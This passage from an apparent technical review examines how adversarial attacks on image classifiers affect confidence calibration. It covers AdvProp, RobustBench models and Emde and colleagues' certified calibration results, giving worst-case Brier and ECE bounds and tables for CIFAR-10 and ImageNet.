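Part of the difference comes from the measures. Unlike AURC, the span and the signed calibration error don't show whether errors receive higher confidence than correct predictions, so a model could look fairly robust on both and still separate its errors from its correct predictions poorly under attack. Ledda and colleagues' main comparison also includes no normally trained network, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training narrows the span.

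The training method probably matters more. AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images and discards the statistics for attacked images after training, so the final network isn't the one that learned to classify attacked images. The *RobustBench* models were instead trained to resist attacks at the budgets used in the test.

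In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) compared normally and adversarially trained networks under attacks that left the predicted labels unchanged. They measured calibration error over bins of equal size. Their selective attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones.

| Network | No attack | Selective | Lower all | Raise all |
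|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 3.1% | 18.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, normal | 3.7% | 47.2% | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

(The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.)

The ImageNet result rules out a complete reversal like the one in the AdvProp network. Suppose every error had a confidence above some level $t$ and every correct prediction had a confidence below it. Accuracy and confidence would then differ by at least $1-t$ on the correct predictions and at least $t$ on the errors. For a model that is right more than half the time, the calibration error would be at least about the error rate for any $t$. A normal ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of ImageNet images, and robust ones usually misclassify more. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a calibration error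 of 11.6%, well below these error rates, even though its attacker had a larger budget than AdvProp's.

Adversarial training against attacks of a realistic size seems to protect confidence, at least on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 evidence is more mixed, because the adversarially trained network's calibration error rose much less than the normal network's under attack but was higher both before and after it. Emde and colleagues trained that network with budgets of only up to 3/255. A direct test would compare the AUROCs of normal and robust networks under the selective attack, but none of these four groups ran one.

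### Certified calibration

A stronger attack can always overturn results like these, so Emde and colleagues also use an extension of randomised smoothing that guarantees both the label and limits on the confidence. Under any $L_2$ perturbation up to a given length, the confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. They use these limits to compute the worst calibration that any such perturbation could cause.

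This is simple for the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction, or 0 for a wrong one. Each image contributes separately, so the worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big]$$

A correct prediction with confidence 0.8 and a lower limit of 0.7 would contribute 0.09 in the worst case, compared with 0.04 without an attack.

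The worst-case ECE is harder to find than the worst-case Brier score because gaps between confidence and correctness can cancel within a bin. Suppose an attacker can move the confidence of a correct prediction between 0.72 and 0.82, and can raise the confidence of a wrong one to at most 0.74. The Brier score is worst when the confidences are 0.72 and 0.74. With bins of width 0.1, both predictions then fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0.23. If the attacker instead raises the correct prediction's confidence to 0.81, the predictions fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.465. Finding the worst case therefore means choosing a bin for every prediction. Emde and colleagues use a numerical search that may miss the true maximum, so their ECE result is an estimate, not a guarantee.

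They then tried to lower these worst cases with adversarial calibration training, which perturbs each training image to worsen calibration rather than to raise the usual loss. One version targets the Brier score and the other the calibration error. The table gives the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 for the best-calibrated models among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy.

| Training | Length 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
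|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial, with further fine-tuning | 10.0% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| Calibration training, Brier score | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Calibration training, calibration error | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

The new training lowered the worst-case ECE by up to 9.3 percentage points at length 1.00, but further fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training achieved half of that reduction. At length 0.50, the ordinary fine-tuning achieved more than four fifths of the best gain. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two points. The remaining worst cases are also large, and a user can have very little assurance about any particular confidence when the worst-case ECE is 47%.

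Certified accuracy and certified calibration improved together for small perturbations but conflicted for large ones. Emde and colleagues suggest that certifying a label against a large perturbation requires a wide margin between the top two classes, which can make the model overconfident. The same confidence limits could also certify a ranking. If a correct prediction's lower limit is above a wrong prediction's upper limit, no attack within the budget can reverse their order. Emde and colleagues don't report how many pairs meet this condition.
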